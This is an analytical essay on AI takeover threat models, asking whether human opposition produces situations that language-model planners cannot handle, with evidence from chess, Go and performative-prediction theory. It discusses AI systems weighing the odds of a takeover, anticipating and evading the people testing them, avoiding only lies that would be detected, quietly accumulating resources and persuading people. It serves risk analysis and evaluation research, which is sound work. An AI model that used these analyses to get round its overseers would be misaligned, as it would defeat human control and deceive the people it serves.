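# Adaptive human opposition as a source of novelty in AI takeover scenarios

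## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

An AI takeover scenario is a story in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of the people affected. The control must be lasting. A bookkeeper who steals from a firm harms it, but he takes it over only if nobody can sack him any more, for example because he has quietly bought up the voting shares.

Researchers and philosophers have debated AI takeover scenarios for most of two decades. Much of the debate is about whether an AI system would come to seek power that nobody meant it to have. A smaller part is about how well such a system could cope with human resistance. People notice things, warn each other and change what they are doing, so a takeover plan that began with familiar steps would soon lead to situations with no precedent. A planner that knew only how such steps had gone before would have little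 to guide it. Some sceptics add that today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are planners of this kind.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a power-seeking AI system with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup, whereas a capable power-seeking system would. The argument from human opposition applies the same point to the system's opponents, since humans would resist a takeover and adapt to what the system does.

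### Terms

A responsive opponent is one whose next move depends on what you have done, such as a doorman who may recognise you after turning you away once. A locked door is not responsive, because it is the same on your second attempt. A precedented opening is a first part of a plan that closely resembles steps already on record, like the book moves at the start of a chess game.

A policy is a rule that maps a situation directly to an action. For example, you pull your hand off a hot stove without first weighing the outcomes. A neural network can also be a policy, such as one that takes a board position and outputs a move.

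A world model is an internal representation that predicts what will follow from an action. A cook who knows that milk will boil over on a high flame has a world model of that small part of cooking. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, an essay on what language models learn, also requires that the model capture cause and effect and that its owner be able to use it to simulate what happens next. The essay's example of a system without a world model is a program that played a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks. It seems to have chosen its moves from pixel patterns specific to that game, with no concept of a paddle or a ball.

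Explicit simulation, or search, means working through possible moves and replies step by step before choosing. Someone planning to ask for a pay rise does this when they reason that if they mention another job offer, their boss will ask who made it, and they will have to say. Implicit anticipation means acting as if one had foreseen the replies, with no visible simulation. For example, a parent might put the scissors on a high shelf without picturing what their toddler would do next.

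Self-play means training a system by having it play against copies of itself. A child who plays both sides of a draughts game does something similar, and when she finds a trick for White, she soon has to answer it as Black.

### The argument in seven steps

The argument below combines claims from several writers. None of them makes the whole argument, and some would reject its conclusion.

1. Any takeover plan will face people who want to stop it.
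2. Those people respond to what they see.
3. Their responses produce situations that are absent from any record.
4. Success in such situations requires anticipating countermoves.
5. Anticipating countermoves requires explicit simulation with a world model.
6. Language models lack a world model.
7. So language models cannot carry out a takeover.

The first four steps would apply equally to a burglar, a general or a company trying to corner a market. Carlsmith holds similar views. He writes that an attempt's success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own ability, and that the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial". He also expects future defenders to be better equipped than those of 2021, with their own AI tools for detecting and containing bad behaviour.

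Ankit Maloo, who works on training AI agents, covers the middle of the argument in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, although he writes about office work, negotiation and trading. In his main example, a new employee asks ChatGPT to draft a message to Priya, an overworked designer whose review he needs. A friend from outside the company approves the draft, which is polite and includes the phrase "no rush". A colleague who knows Priya tells him not to send it, because "no rush" will lead her to put the request behind fifteen others with deadlines. The colleague suggests stating the problem and asking for fifteen minutes before Friday. Maloo's explanation is that the colleague simulated how Priya would react, while the friend judged the text.

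Priya is only busy, but Maloo's trading example has real adversaries, and it shows how a response creates novelty. When a trader acts on a signal, other traders detect this and the profit shrinks. Then someone fakes the signal to take the first trader's money. The old pattern fails because the first trader's use of it led others to respond.

These four steps rest on assumptions. People can respond only to what they see, so a plan would meet no countermoves while it stayed secret. Carlsmith lists secrecy among the factors that would decide an attempt, and notes that manufacturing and large-scale research need infrastructure that is hard to hide. A system might also succeed without anticipating people's responses. It might get by on trial and error if it could survive its mistakes, or it might be so much stronger than its opponents that their responses made no difference, as much of the classic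 literature on AI risk assumes. The argument from opposition applies when the two sides are close enough in strength for the weaker side's choices to matter.

### Why the first four steps do not need the rest

Step 5 contains two claims. The first is that anticipation needs a world model, which is partly supported by a theorem that sufficiently general agents contain world models. The second is that the planner must run the model explicitly, move by move. A planner could satisfy the first without the second, as the parent with the scissors does. Suppose a trained network that never searched still chose moves that left its opponents without a good answer. Steps 1 to 4 would all hold, and the network would have met the demand for anticipation, so its lack of explicit simulation would not have protected its opponents.

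Carlsmith's account of planning allows for such a case. By "agentic planning" he means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. He requires no particular algorithm, only that the system do something "close enough" to modelling consequences and choosing by them that an observer can predict its behaviour on that assumption. He says all complex thought consists of many simple if-then steps, so finding heuristics inside a system does not settle whether it plans. He counts the board-game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as planners. He is unsure about AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft, and he adds that the outputs of a language model such as GPT-3 need not reveal whether planning produced them.

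Maloo's essay makes a similar concession, perhaps unintentionally. He writes that experts model their counterparties after years among people who exploit mistakes, and "do it without thinking". Priya's colleague may never have simulated anything, because years of unanswered messages could have taught her to put in a date and leave out "no rush". In a familiar office, she would write the same message whether she simulated Priya or relied on habit. The two explanations lead to different predictions when someone like Priya behaves in a way the colleague has never seen, which is why the dispute about step 5 is about novel situations.

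Step 6 is the most contested. Marcus, one of its best-known defenders, compares language models with ordinary software in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. A video game keeps an explicit record of its map, its characters' positions and what the hero is carrying, and he argues that language models are built without one. His claim is about classical world models, which programmers build deliberately and can inspect. A language model mixes whatever it has learnt about the world into the same network that chooses its next word, so it may have learnt a world model even though it has no separate component for one.

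Some evidence suggests that it can. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi et al., 2025) recounts earlier findings that language models can form internal representations matching the state of a game in which both players see everything, and it takes the question to poker, where players hold hidden cards. A defender of step 6 can fairly object that representing the present state is less than predicting what an action will lead to.

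Sui, Zhang and colleagues report in *What-If Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models do badly in fast team-battle video games, partly because they reason too little about what will happen next, which supports the sceptic. Their remedy is to train a language model to describe, in ordinary sentences, how the game will change after each candidate action. This trains the model to be an explicit world model, so step 6 seems to describe only how developers have trained most models so far.

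Maloo also attributes the weakness to training, in which human raters reward answers that look good in isolation and nobody grades the model on what the other side did next. He thinks a robust adversarial reasoner has to notice that a situation is strategic, work out who is involved and what they want, simulate how they will adapt, and pick a move that survives the likely reactions. He grants that good prompting can get current models through every step after the first, but he doubts that it can make them notice when a person is probing them for weaknesses. He also thinks that learning from text permanently handicaps them, because people seldom write down the reasoning behind a move. Yet he proposes training models among other agents who react, and grading them on outcomes. If that would work, step 6 describes current practice, not a limit on what language models can become.

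The conclusion also applies only to language models on their own, so it would not cover a product that combined a language model with a separate search program.

### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking takeover

The seven steps are about whether an attempt would succeed. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks what has to hold before a system would rationally make one. He counts a system as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead there, and he assumes that its estimate of its chances is reasonably accurate. Four of his conditions concern its ability to plan:

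- It can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and execute them.
- Planning of this kind drives its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be capable of producing an effective plan and still not choose its words by predicting their consequences.
- Its later behaviour is coherent enough to carry the plan through. People who resolve to go to the gym every day often fail here.
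- Its search over plans includes takeover plans.

The last condition can fail in two ways. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone who goes to fetch you a coffee does not consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea at once if it came up. In the other, a sociopath who feels no guilt would gladly rob an elderly neighbour, but the possibility has never occurred to him, so he is safe only until he thinks of it.

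The argument also assumes that at least some of the system's goals concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to happen and help achieve them. If a system's only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes longer would not help.

Finally the incentives have to favour the attempt. Carlsmith treats this as roughly a comparison of expected values, and a simple inequality conveys the idea. Let p be the probability of success, A the value the system places on having taken over, I the cost to it of what it would have to do on the way (lying, say, if its training has made it averse to lying), F the value of a failed attempt, and B the value of its best option without takeover. Then it makes the attempt if

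p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > B.

In an invented example, success is worth 100 after subtracting I, the peaceful option is worth 60, and failure is worth 0. The attempt is then worthwhile only if p, the probability of success, exceeds 60 per cent. If failure is instead worth −100, because people retrain or delete a system they catch, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

Human opposition enters mainly through p, and what people do to a system they have caught enters through F. Anticipating countermoves well raises p, however the system does it. Carlsmith objects that the classic arguments assume the system could succeed by a wide variety of routes, with p close to 1, so the other terms hardly matter. Once p is well below 1, the system's other wants and its aversion to failure can determine whether it attempts a takeover. Step 7 is less reassuring if his assumption of accurate self-assessment fails,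 because an overconfident system could attempt a takeover it had no means of completing.

### Reassurance or warning sign

Sceptics use the argument for reassurance, though some take less from it than step 7 offers. In an online discussion of what a takeover plan might look like, one participant guessed that AI systems would not plan as people do. People need a simple grand strategy to coordinate around, such as a landing in northern France, while even a weak AI might pursue a thousand plans at once. The participant then paraphrased a private reply from the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who suggested that planning may not be easy for agents built on language models, since they are particularly weak at medium-term planning and at recovering when plans go wrong. The first agents that could endanger humanity might therefore be unusually bad at both. Another participant pointed out that weak systems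 will arrive before strong ones, so the first takeover attempts will probably come from weak systems, and perhaps even the first success.

The reply is second-hand and comes with no measurements. It is also a weaker claim than step 6, since an agent that recovers badly can still improve. But it concerns the skill that would matter under opposition, which is knowing what to do after the plan has failed.

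Others accept steps 1 to 4 and think developers should watch for that skill. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that developers should test for. Its description includes adapting plans sensibly to "unexpected obstacles or adversaries" and generalising to novel settings without relying heavily on trial and error. The description doesn't mention explicit simulation, so it would also cover a system that anticipated implicitly. The paper recommends testing weaker models for early signs before training a stronger one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators examine sustained planning and performance under unfamiliar conditions, and repeat the assessment as a system acquires new tools and responsibilities.

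A system good at anticipating people may also anticipate the people testing it, which weakens this warning sign. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave where humans will catch and correct them, and more strategic ones to forecast which attempts humans would detect. Training can make this worse, since penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would discover. Years without incident are therefore compatible with systems being either very bad or very good at anticipating people. Carlsmith suggests that developers may put much of their effort into deliberately provoking power-seeking behaviour in contained environments they are confident they can control.

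## Why does an opponent who responds make a familiar opening lead somewhere new?

According to steps 2 and 3, people respond to what they see of a plan, and their responses lead to situations that no record contains. This can happen by accident, because a long plan meets many replies and each could go several ways. It can also happen on purpose, because an opponent can choose a reply nobody has seen before.

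### Branching

Suppose a plan needs ten exchanges with other people, and each reply has a 0.8 chance of matching something on record. If the replies are independent, all ten match with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the plan will probably meet at least one reply with no match on record, even though each reply is likely to be familiar. If the chance is 0.95 instead, the probability that every reply matches is about 0.60 for ten exchanges and 0.08 for fifty. The conclusion depends heavily on the chance that each reply is familiar, which nobody has measured for takeover plans.

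Chess gives a rough measure of how soon play leaves known lines. In *Measuring Chess Experts’ Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) compared 76,562 games from 2008, between players of average to master strength, with the opening tree in Fritz, a commercial chess program. The tree holds the significant opening moves that people have played or analysed. The average game left the tree after 16.76 ply (a ply is one move by one side) and lasted 78.73. Masters stayed in it for 18.01 ply and the weakest group for 14.26. If every ply had the same chance of matching, an average of 16.76 would imply a chance of about 0.94. That is close to the more generous of the two figures above, but nearly four-fifths of the average game still took place outside the tree.

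The chance of leaving the tree isn't constant from move to move, though. If it were, games would leave at widely scattered points, with a standard deviation of about 17 ply, and the most likely point would be the first move. Chassy and Gobet's standard deviations are only 6 or 7 ply, with medians from 14 to 18. Early replies nearly always match the tree, and then over a fairly short stretch they stop matching. A plan could likewise seem well precedented for some time, with little sign of how soon that would end.

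The figure also depends on which past games are used for comparison. *When does a Lichess player experience a new move on average?*, a Lichess blog post, compares 207 amateur games with the players' own past games and puts the first new position after 5.7 full moves, or about 11 ply. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. It simulated 50 games in which a chess engine picked among its three best moves, and found new games beyond about move nine. The share of positions on record was lowest around move thirty. It began to rise again around move 49 because published tables cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, so a game can leave the record and later return to it.

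Collecting more games helps only slowly. *Analyse large échelle de parties d’échecs avec des moteurs* (2016) covers almost 5 million chess games containing 270 million different positions, or about 54 per game.

Games of the board game Go diverge from earlier recorded games about as fast. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the data contains. More than half of these novel moves came before move 10, and by move 21 about 99 per cent of openings were new. The measure is strict, since it counts two games as different even if they reach the same position by a different order of moves.

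Openings look much more repetitive by a looser measure. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024, treating mirror images and rotations of the board as the same. It found only 256 different pairs, and eight of them accounted for 90 per cent of the games.

So the chance of a match depends on what counts as a match. A reply described as "the staff rang the police" has many precedents, but it has none if the description includes the wording of the call and who was on duty. A defender of step 3 who uses the strict description will always be right, but the novelty this proves may not matter.

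### Choosing the unfamiliar reply

The arithmetic above assumes that opponents choose their replies at random, but an opponent can leave the record deliberately. If eight out of ten decent replies are familiar, a random choice stays on record with probability 0.8, while an opponent who wants to leave it can pick one of the other two at the first exchange. It then matters how much the least damaging unfamiliar reply would set that opponent back.

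Chess players sometimes leave the known openings deliberately. Chassy and Gobet distinguish players who leave because they don't know the openings from players who have found a new idea, often at home with a computer, and saved it for a suitable opponent. They can't always tell the two apart. The weaker player left the known openings first in 53 per cent of games, which suggests that ignorance accounts for some of the departures.

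They also calculate how many moves a master would have to memorise to defend himself. If he prepares one reply to each of three plausible moves by the opponent at each turn, down to 18 ply and for both colours, he must learn about 98,000 moves. He is still predictable, because he always answers the same move in the same way, so opponents can prepare something new for him. Learning a second set of openings doubles the work and leaves him exposed to surprises in both sets. To have two moves ready in every position, against an opponent who also has two, he would have to learn more than a million moves.

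Chess programs can have the same weakness. Many start from an opening book, a stored list of good moves. According to *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, if the book leaves out moves that are only slightly worse than the best one, an opponent can play such a move early, and the program then has to rely on search.

Shin and colleagues' study of professional Go can be used to estimate how much worse unfamiliar moves are than other moves. They used KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, to estimate the winning chances after each professional's move and after the program's own choice in the same position. A move's quality score is 100 minus the difference between the two, in percentage points. They then compared scores before and after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Before, the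 novel move in a game, the one that left the record of earlier games, scored only about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, the scores of other moves rose by 0.60 and those of novel moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

Professionals also began to depart from recorded games at an earlier move. This went against the long-run trend, because the number of recorded games grows every year, which pushes the first novel move later.

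Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues set aside the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched the program's choice, the rest had still improved. So had replies made just after an opponent strayed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out. The rise in novelty also hardly altered when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated to just before the change. They leave open whether novelty caused the better play. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on experts, describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence that the programs themselves mattered. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new software did not significantly improve, while their peers with access did.

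If this carries over to other kinds of contest, the AI tools that Carlsmith expects future defenders to have would make it easier for them to come up with surprises. It may not carry over, because Go players can test an idea thousands of times in private against a program that evaluates it correctly, and nobody has such a program for politics or policing.

The strategist Edward Luttwak built a theory of war around choices of this sort in *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987). In ordinary life a wide, straight road is better than a narrow, winding one, but an army may do better on the bad road because the enemy is less likely to be waiting there. Luttwak calls this logic paradoxical, since the road is good because it is bad. The advantage disappears once armies habitually take bad roads, because their enemies will guard those roads. Troops who take the bad road also arrive late, tired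 and short of supplies.

### When using a rule changes what people do

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published posthumously in 1832, complained that earlier writers had treated war as a matter of weapons, fortifications and the movement of armies. In his view, this had as little to do with fighting as the swordsmith's trade has to do with fencing. A smith works on metal, which doesn't react, while each side in war acts on an opponent who does. Clausewitz thought this made it impossible to reduce the conduct of war to fixed rules.

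In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a similar objection to economists' practice of predicting the effects of new policies from equations fitted to past data. He pointed out that the equations summarised decisions people had made under the old policies, and that people would decide differently under new ones. The usual example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government raised inflation on purpose to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and the old relationship would no longer hold.

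Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the idea in a general mathematical form. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D, which describes how often each kind of case occurs. They replace D with D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the rule in use, so the distribution depends on the rule. In their example, a bank predicts that an applicant may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Their framework includes, as a special case, people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a known rule.

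The bank's prediction helps to make itself true. An opponent's response does the reverse, and a small change to another of their examples, a biased coin, shows how. Imagine a goalkeeper who forecasts where penalties will go. In the old records, 80 per cent of kicks by right-footed players went to the keeper's right, and left-footed players were the mirror image. Once the keeper acts on his forecasts, the kickers notice. For every point by which his forecast departs from 50 per cent, they shift by half a point the other way. Each time, he replaces his forecast with the latest figure:

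| Forecast for a right-footed kicker | Share of kicks that then go to the keeper's right |
|---|---|
| 80% (from the old records) | 65% |
| 65% | 72.5% |
| 72.5% | 68.75% |
| 68.75% | 70.6% |

The figures converge on 70 per cent, where the forecast is correct for the behaviour it causes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. His records of the old kicks were accurate, but using them changed the kicks, so he lost their benefit. The average squared error of his first forecast would have been 0.16 on the old kicks but is 0.25 on the new ones, the same as if he had ignored the records and said 50 per cent every time.

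Suppose instead that the kickers shift by a full point for every point of his forecast. He forecasts 80 per cent and gets 50. When he changes his forecast to 50, the kickers go back to 80, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles down if the measure of error is well behaved and a small change in the rule has only a limited effect on people. If either condition is missing, it can fail to settle. The goalkeeper could still reach a stable forecast of 65 per cent by adjusting it a little at a time.

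Recent theory has relaxed these conditions considerably. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability however people respond to the rule. These methods learn as they go, and their average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) extends the guarantees to any pattern of response, including sudden jumps, for a common class of error measures. Its definition of stability lets the learner choose a rule at random from a mixture each time.

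This implies that a planner could learn rules that survive people's responses, but it would need many rounds, and a planner whose takeover attempt failed might not get another. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that the same rule always draws the same response, whereas people who have seen a trick once will often respond differently the next time. And stability only means that the forecasts are right, so our goalkeeper at 70 per cent will still sometimes guess wrong, even though he knows how often.

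The theory leaves open how strongly people respond in practice, and they may hardly respond at all. *The Lucas critique in practice*, a Federal Reserve working paper, examined all the articles in a large citation index that cite Lucas's 1976 paper. It found virtually no evidence supporting his critique, and its own test, on the demand for money in the United Kingdom, went against it. People who had noticed a takeover attempt would have much more reason to resist it than people deciding how much cash to hold have to frustrate a central bank. Still, the finding is a warning that step 2 is an empirical claim about people, who may fail to notice a change or have other things to do.

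### Unrecorded, or new in kind

The goalkeeper did badly because the proportions of kicks going left and right changed, even though the kicks themselves were familiar. Chess players constantly reach positions that nobody has seen, and mostly they cope. So a situation can be new without requiring a new kind of response, and step 4 holds only if a new kind of response is required.

Chassy and Gobet distinguish monochrestic, or single-use, knowledge, which applies to only one situation, such as the right ninth move in one line of one opening, from polychrestic, or multi-use, knowledge, which carries over to other situations, such as the principle that you should get your king to safety. A surprise in the opening immediately makes the single-use knowledge useless but leaves most of the multi-use knowledge intact. Chassy and Gobet cite research in which players handled positions from openings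 they specialised in about one standard deviation better than positions from other openings. That is roughly the difference between a grandmaster and a master, and on the chess rating scale it gives the stronger player about a 76 per cent chance of winning. A grandmaster outside their specialised openings is therefore at a serious disadvantage but still plays at about a master's level.

Beheim's history of Go shows how much of the novelty in a game can be superficial. He confirms that play changed after superhuman programs arrived, with a spike in 2018 that was brief and modest by historical standards. But the main families of openings have stayed the same since the mid-twentieth century, with new sequences appearing within them. He contrasts this with the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals tried radically different openings, nearly all of which had vanished by the 1990s.

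Pleiss and colleagues test the distinction directly on language models, using 500 chess positions of each of three kinds. Familiar positions appear at least 1,000 times in the database of strong players' games. Unrecorded positions come from ten random moves by each side and are absent from the database, though they still look roughly like chess. Strange positions have the pieces scattered over the board at random. The researchers scored each answer by how many centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) it lost compared with the best move, and gave an illegal move the maximum loss of 1,000.

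With little or no reasoning allowed, Google's Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 centipawns in the familiar positions, 207 in the unrecorded ones and 729 in the strange ones, where more than half its moves were illegal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern with larger losses, although 200 of its 500 answers on the strange positions hit a length limit. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network built for chess that also does some search, made no illegal moves, and with two seconds a move its average loss was between 4 and 54 centipawns for every kind of position. Some chess networks play unrecorded positions well without any search.

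When OpenAI's GPT-5 did a moderate amount of reasoning before answering, its average loss fell by 85 per cent in the unrecorded positions and by 65 per cent in the strange ones, where it still lost about 299 centipawns a move, compared with 12 in the familiar positions. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models to use what they already know. Their results fit that conclusion, but positions with randomly scattered pieces may also be harder, and the study had no human players for comparison. The researchers regard the illegal moves as stronger evidence than the weak moves, because the rules of chess are the same in every position.

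The models with little reasoning struggled in the unrecorded positions, losing two to four pawns a move. But twenty random ply produce stranger positions than a good player's prepared surprise does. Most new positions in serious chess are more like familiar ones, and general knowledge helps a lot in them. So step 3 does not by itself imply step 4, because a planner could meet one unprecedented situation after another and handle each with methods it already had.

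Chess may make step 4 look weaker than it is, because a chess player can surprise you only within the rules, while people outside games can change the rules. When card counters began winning at blackjack, casinos threw some of them out and started dealing from several decks at once, so the counters were no longer playing the game they had practised. Counters who understood the arithmetic behind their single-deck table worked out a new one, but those who had only memorised the table did not know how to play the new game.

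## Is opposition the main source of novelty, or one of several?

The card counters met an unfamiliar game because the casinos had changed it to stop them. A takeover plan could also reach unfamiliar situations that no opponent had caused. It would rely on new technology and pursue something nobody has ever achieved, without rehearsal, among billions of people who were mostly occupied with other things. If these conditions alone would take the plan beyond what the record covers, step 3 attributes novelty to opposition that would have arisen without it.

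One way to check is to imagine removing each source of novelty in turn and ask whether the plan would then have precedents. This can mislead when several sources are each enough to make the plan novel, because removing one would still leave it without precedents. Similarly, someone who oversleeps on the day of a train strike would have been late for work anyway, but oversleeping can still make people late. So it also helps to ask whether each source would make the plan novel on its own.

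### Technology, scale, a single chance and other people

New technology is the hardest source of novelty to imagine away, because an AI system capable of takeover would itself be new. It is easier to imagine a coup without the technology. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even today's dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that advanced AI could remove this dependence. Without the AI, it would be an ordinary coup, which has plenty of precedents, so technology does well on the removal test. But a machine doesn't change its behaviour to frustrate its owner, who can try it out in private until it is familiar, as an army does with a new gun on a firing range.

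Scale is also a source of novelty. Nobody has ever controlled the whole world, so a plan to do so would be unprecedented whether or not anyone opposed it. Takeovers of single countries do have precedents. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters aiming at the whole world would also have to keep every foreign army out, so much of what scale adds is more opposition. But some of the challenges would be new even if everyone cooperated, such as running the world afterwards.

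Having a single chance prevents the planner from getting used to unfamiliar situations, though it doesn't create them. A burglar who could rewind the night whenever the alarm went off would soon know the house thoroughly, including how the owner reacts to each noise. The owner would forget every attempt and react the same way the next time, so opposition would hardly trouble the burglar. If the owner remembered earlier attempts, practice would help the burglar much less.

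People who are not opponents can also be unpredictable, and when a plan involves many of them, they may add more novelty than opponents do. In an invented example, a plan involves two exchanges with opponents and fifty with people who have no interest in stopping it, such as suppliers and clerks. If the chance that a reply matches something on record is 0.5 for opponents and 0.95 for everybody else, and the replies are independent, the probability that every reply matches is 0.5² × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.02. If the two opponents were as predictable as everybody else, it would still be only 0.07. With eight bystanders instead of fifty, the same change would raise it from 0.17 to 0.60. A takeover would involve a great many people, so the case with fifty is probably closer to reality.

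Opposition is therefore probably not the main source of novelty, in the sense of producing most unrecorded situations. But an opponent can choose a novel response deliberately, as chess players do in the opening, and will tend to choose one that harms the planner. If one of your ten windows is unlatched, a gust that hits one window at random has a one in ten chance of blowing it open, whereas a burglar who checks them all will find it. Surprises from bystanders will also sometimes help the planner, and they cause problems for the defenders too. Someone arguing for this view would do better to claim that opposition is the main source of damaging novelty. Step 4 needs only this narrower claim, since general knowledge is often enough to deal with harmless novelty.

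### Barak and Edelman on the limits of foresight

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue against takeover, starting from ordinary unpredictability. They divide goals into short-term and long-term ones. A short-term goal leads to something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software, a bridge design or a won game of chess. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has run its course.

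They then argue that a takeover has two requirements. The first is a powerful AI system with long-term goals, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key domains only systems with long-term goals are powerful, which they doubt. The second condition matters because the system would face people who, unlike people today, had powerful AI systems with short-term goals to write their software, check their security and watch other AI systems.

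Their main reason for doubt is that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. Heavy computation greatly improves weather forecasts over days and weeks, but beyond that they are no better than simple rules of thumb. As an invented example, suppose a party's lead in the polls keeps nine-tenths of its distance from its long-run average each day and also changes by a random amount. Someone who knows today's lead exactly can account for 81 per cent of the variation in tomorrow's lead, 23 per cent a week ahead and 0.2 per cent a month ahead. Someone who knows only the long-run average can account for none of it.

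Plans that branch on other people's replies do even worse. With three plausible replies at each of ten turns, a planner would have to prepare for 59,049 sequences, and real people can reply in more than three ways. Barak and Edelman think such plans are far less useful in the world than in chess, or even poker, because the world is much less predictable.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors could understand the reason and check whether the share rose. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The directors would have to follow it blindly, and would benefit only if they kept following it. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies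 pay off, and doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

They also expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they think long-term goals will not reliably emerge from that training. They expect this because, if a system earns its reward only after a long series of actions and each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of ever receiving a useful signal shrinks exponentially. With a 5 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, 60 per cent of attempts survive ten steps but only 0.6 per cent survive a hundred. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try something else, but nobody can do that in the real world.

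They give the example of GPT-3, which its developers trained to predict the next word. Text that repeats "blah" forever becomes very easy to predict after the first few repetitions, so a system that maximized its total score would make a few bad predictions and then write "blah" indefinitely. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately on text that people had written.

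Barak and Edelman say they hold these views with moderate confidence. Their conclusion is close to step 7, but they reach it by doubting step 4. They think neither side can foresee countermoves far ahead, so a planner who could do so slightly better would gain little.

### Replies

Unpredictability hampers the defenders too. If nobody can see more than a month ahead, the defenders can't tell which of today's harmless-looking developments will matter next year. Which side this helps depends on who would win if neither could see far ahead. Humans start in control, so a stalemate would suit them.

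A planner may also not need to predict far ahead. If one of two rivals wins each of a series of small contests with probability 0.55, it has about an 82 per cent chance of being ahead after a hundred contests and about a 99.9 per cent chance after a thousand, even if it never thinks beyond the current contest. The same is true of the invented polls, where the expert who can't predict next month can still use tomorrow's forecast every day. Reacting well would then matter more than predicting far ahead. This is a problem for Barak and Edelman only if the planner reacts better than people with short-term AI assistants, so the quality of those assistants is decisive.

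Readers who discussed the essay online raised doubts about the assistants. One pointed out that humans might come to rely on AI systems to contain other AI systems, and that the defending systems might have bad goals and join the other side. Another objected that even short-term tasks can be hard to specify, since you must decide exactly what counts as "preventing a break-in".

Some long-range facts are also easy to predict. July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. A planner can likewise expect money, computing power and influential friends to be useful whatever happens, and can collect them without a detailed plan. Barak and Edelman's argument counts against elaborate schemes much more than against steady accumulation, which is less likely to alarm people because companies and politicians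 do it all the time.

### The premises of 2022 in 2026

Some of the essay's factual premises are out of date. Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it routinely on general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes pausing some of this training on its latest models for two weeks as a precaution, which would have made little sense if the training hardly affected them.

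The essay was also sceptical about AI systems manipulating people, on the grounds that superior intelligence is of limited help in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results contradict the essay's view of persuasion, but they don't bear on its claim about distant horizons, because the effects of persuasion show within a conversation.

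The expectation that AI would be strongest at short tasks has held up better. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction cut its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most METR's tasks can reliably measure. A 16-hour task whose result somebody can check is still a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition.

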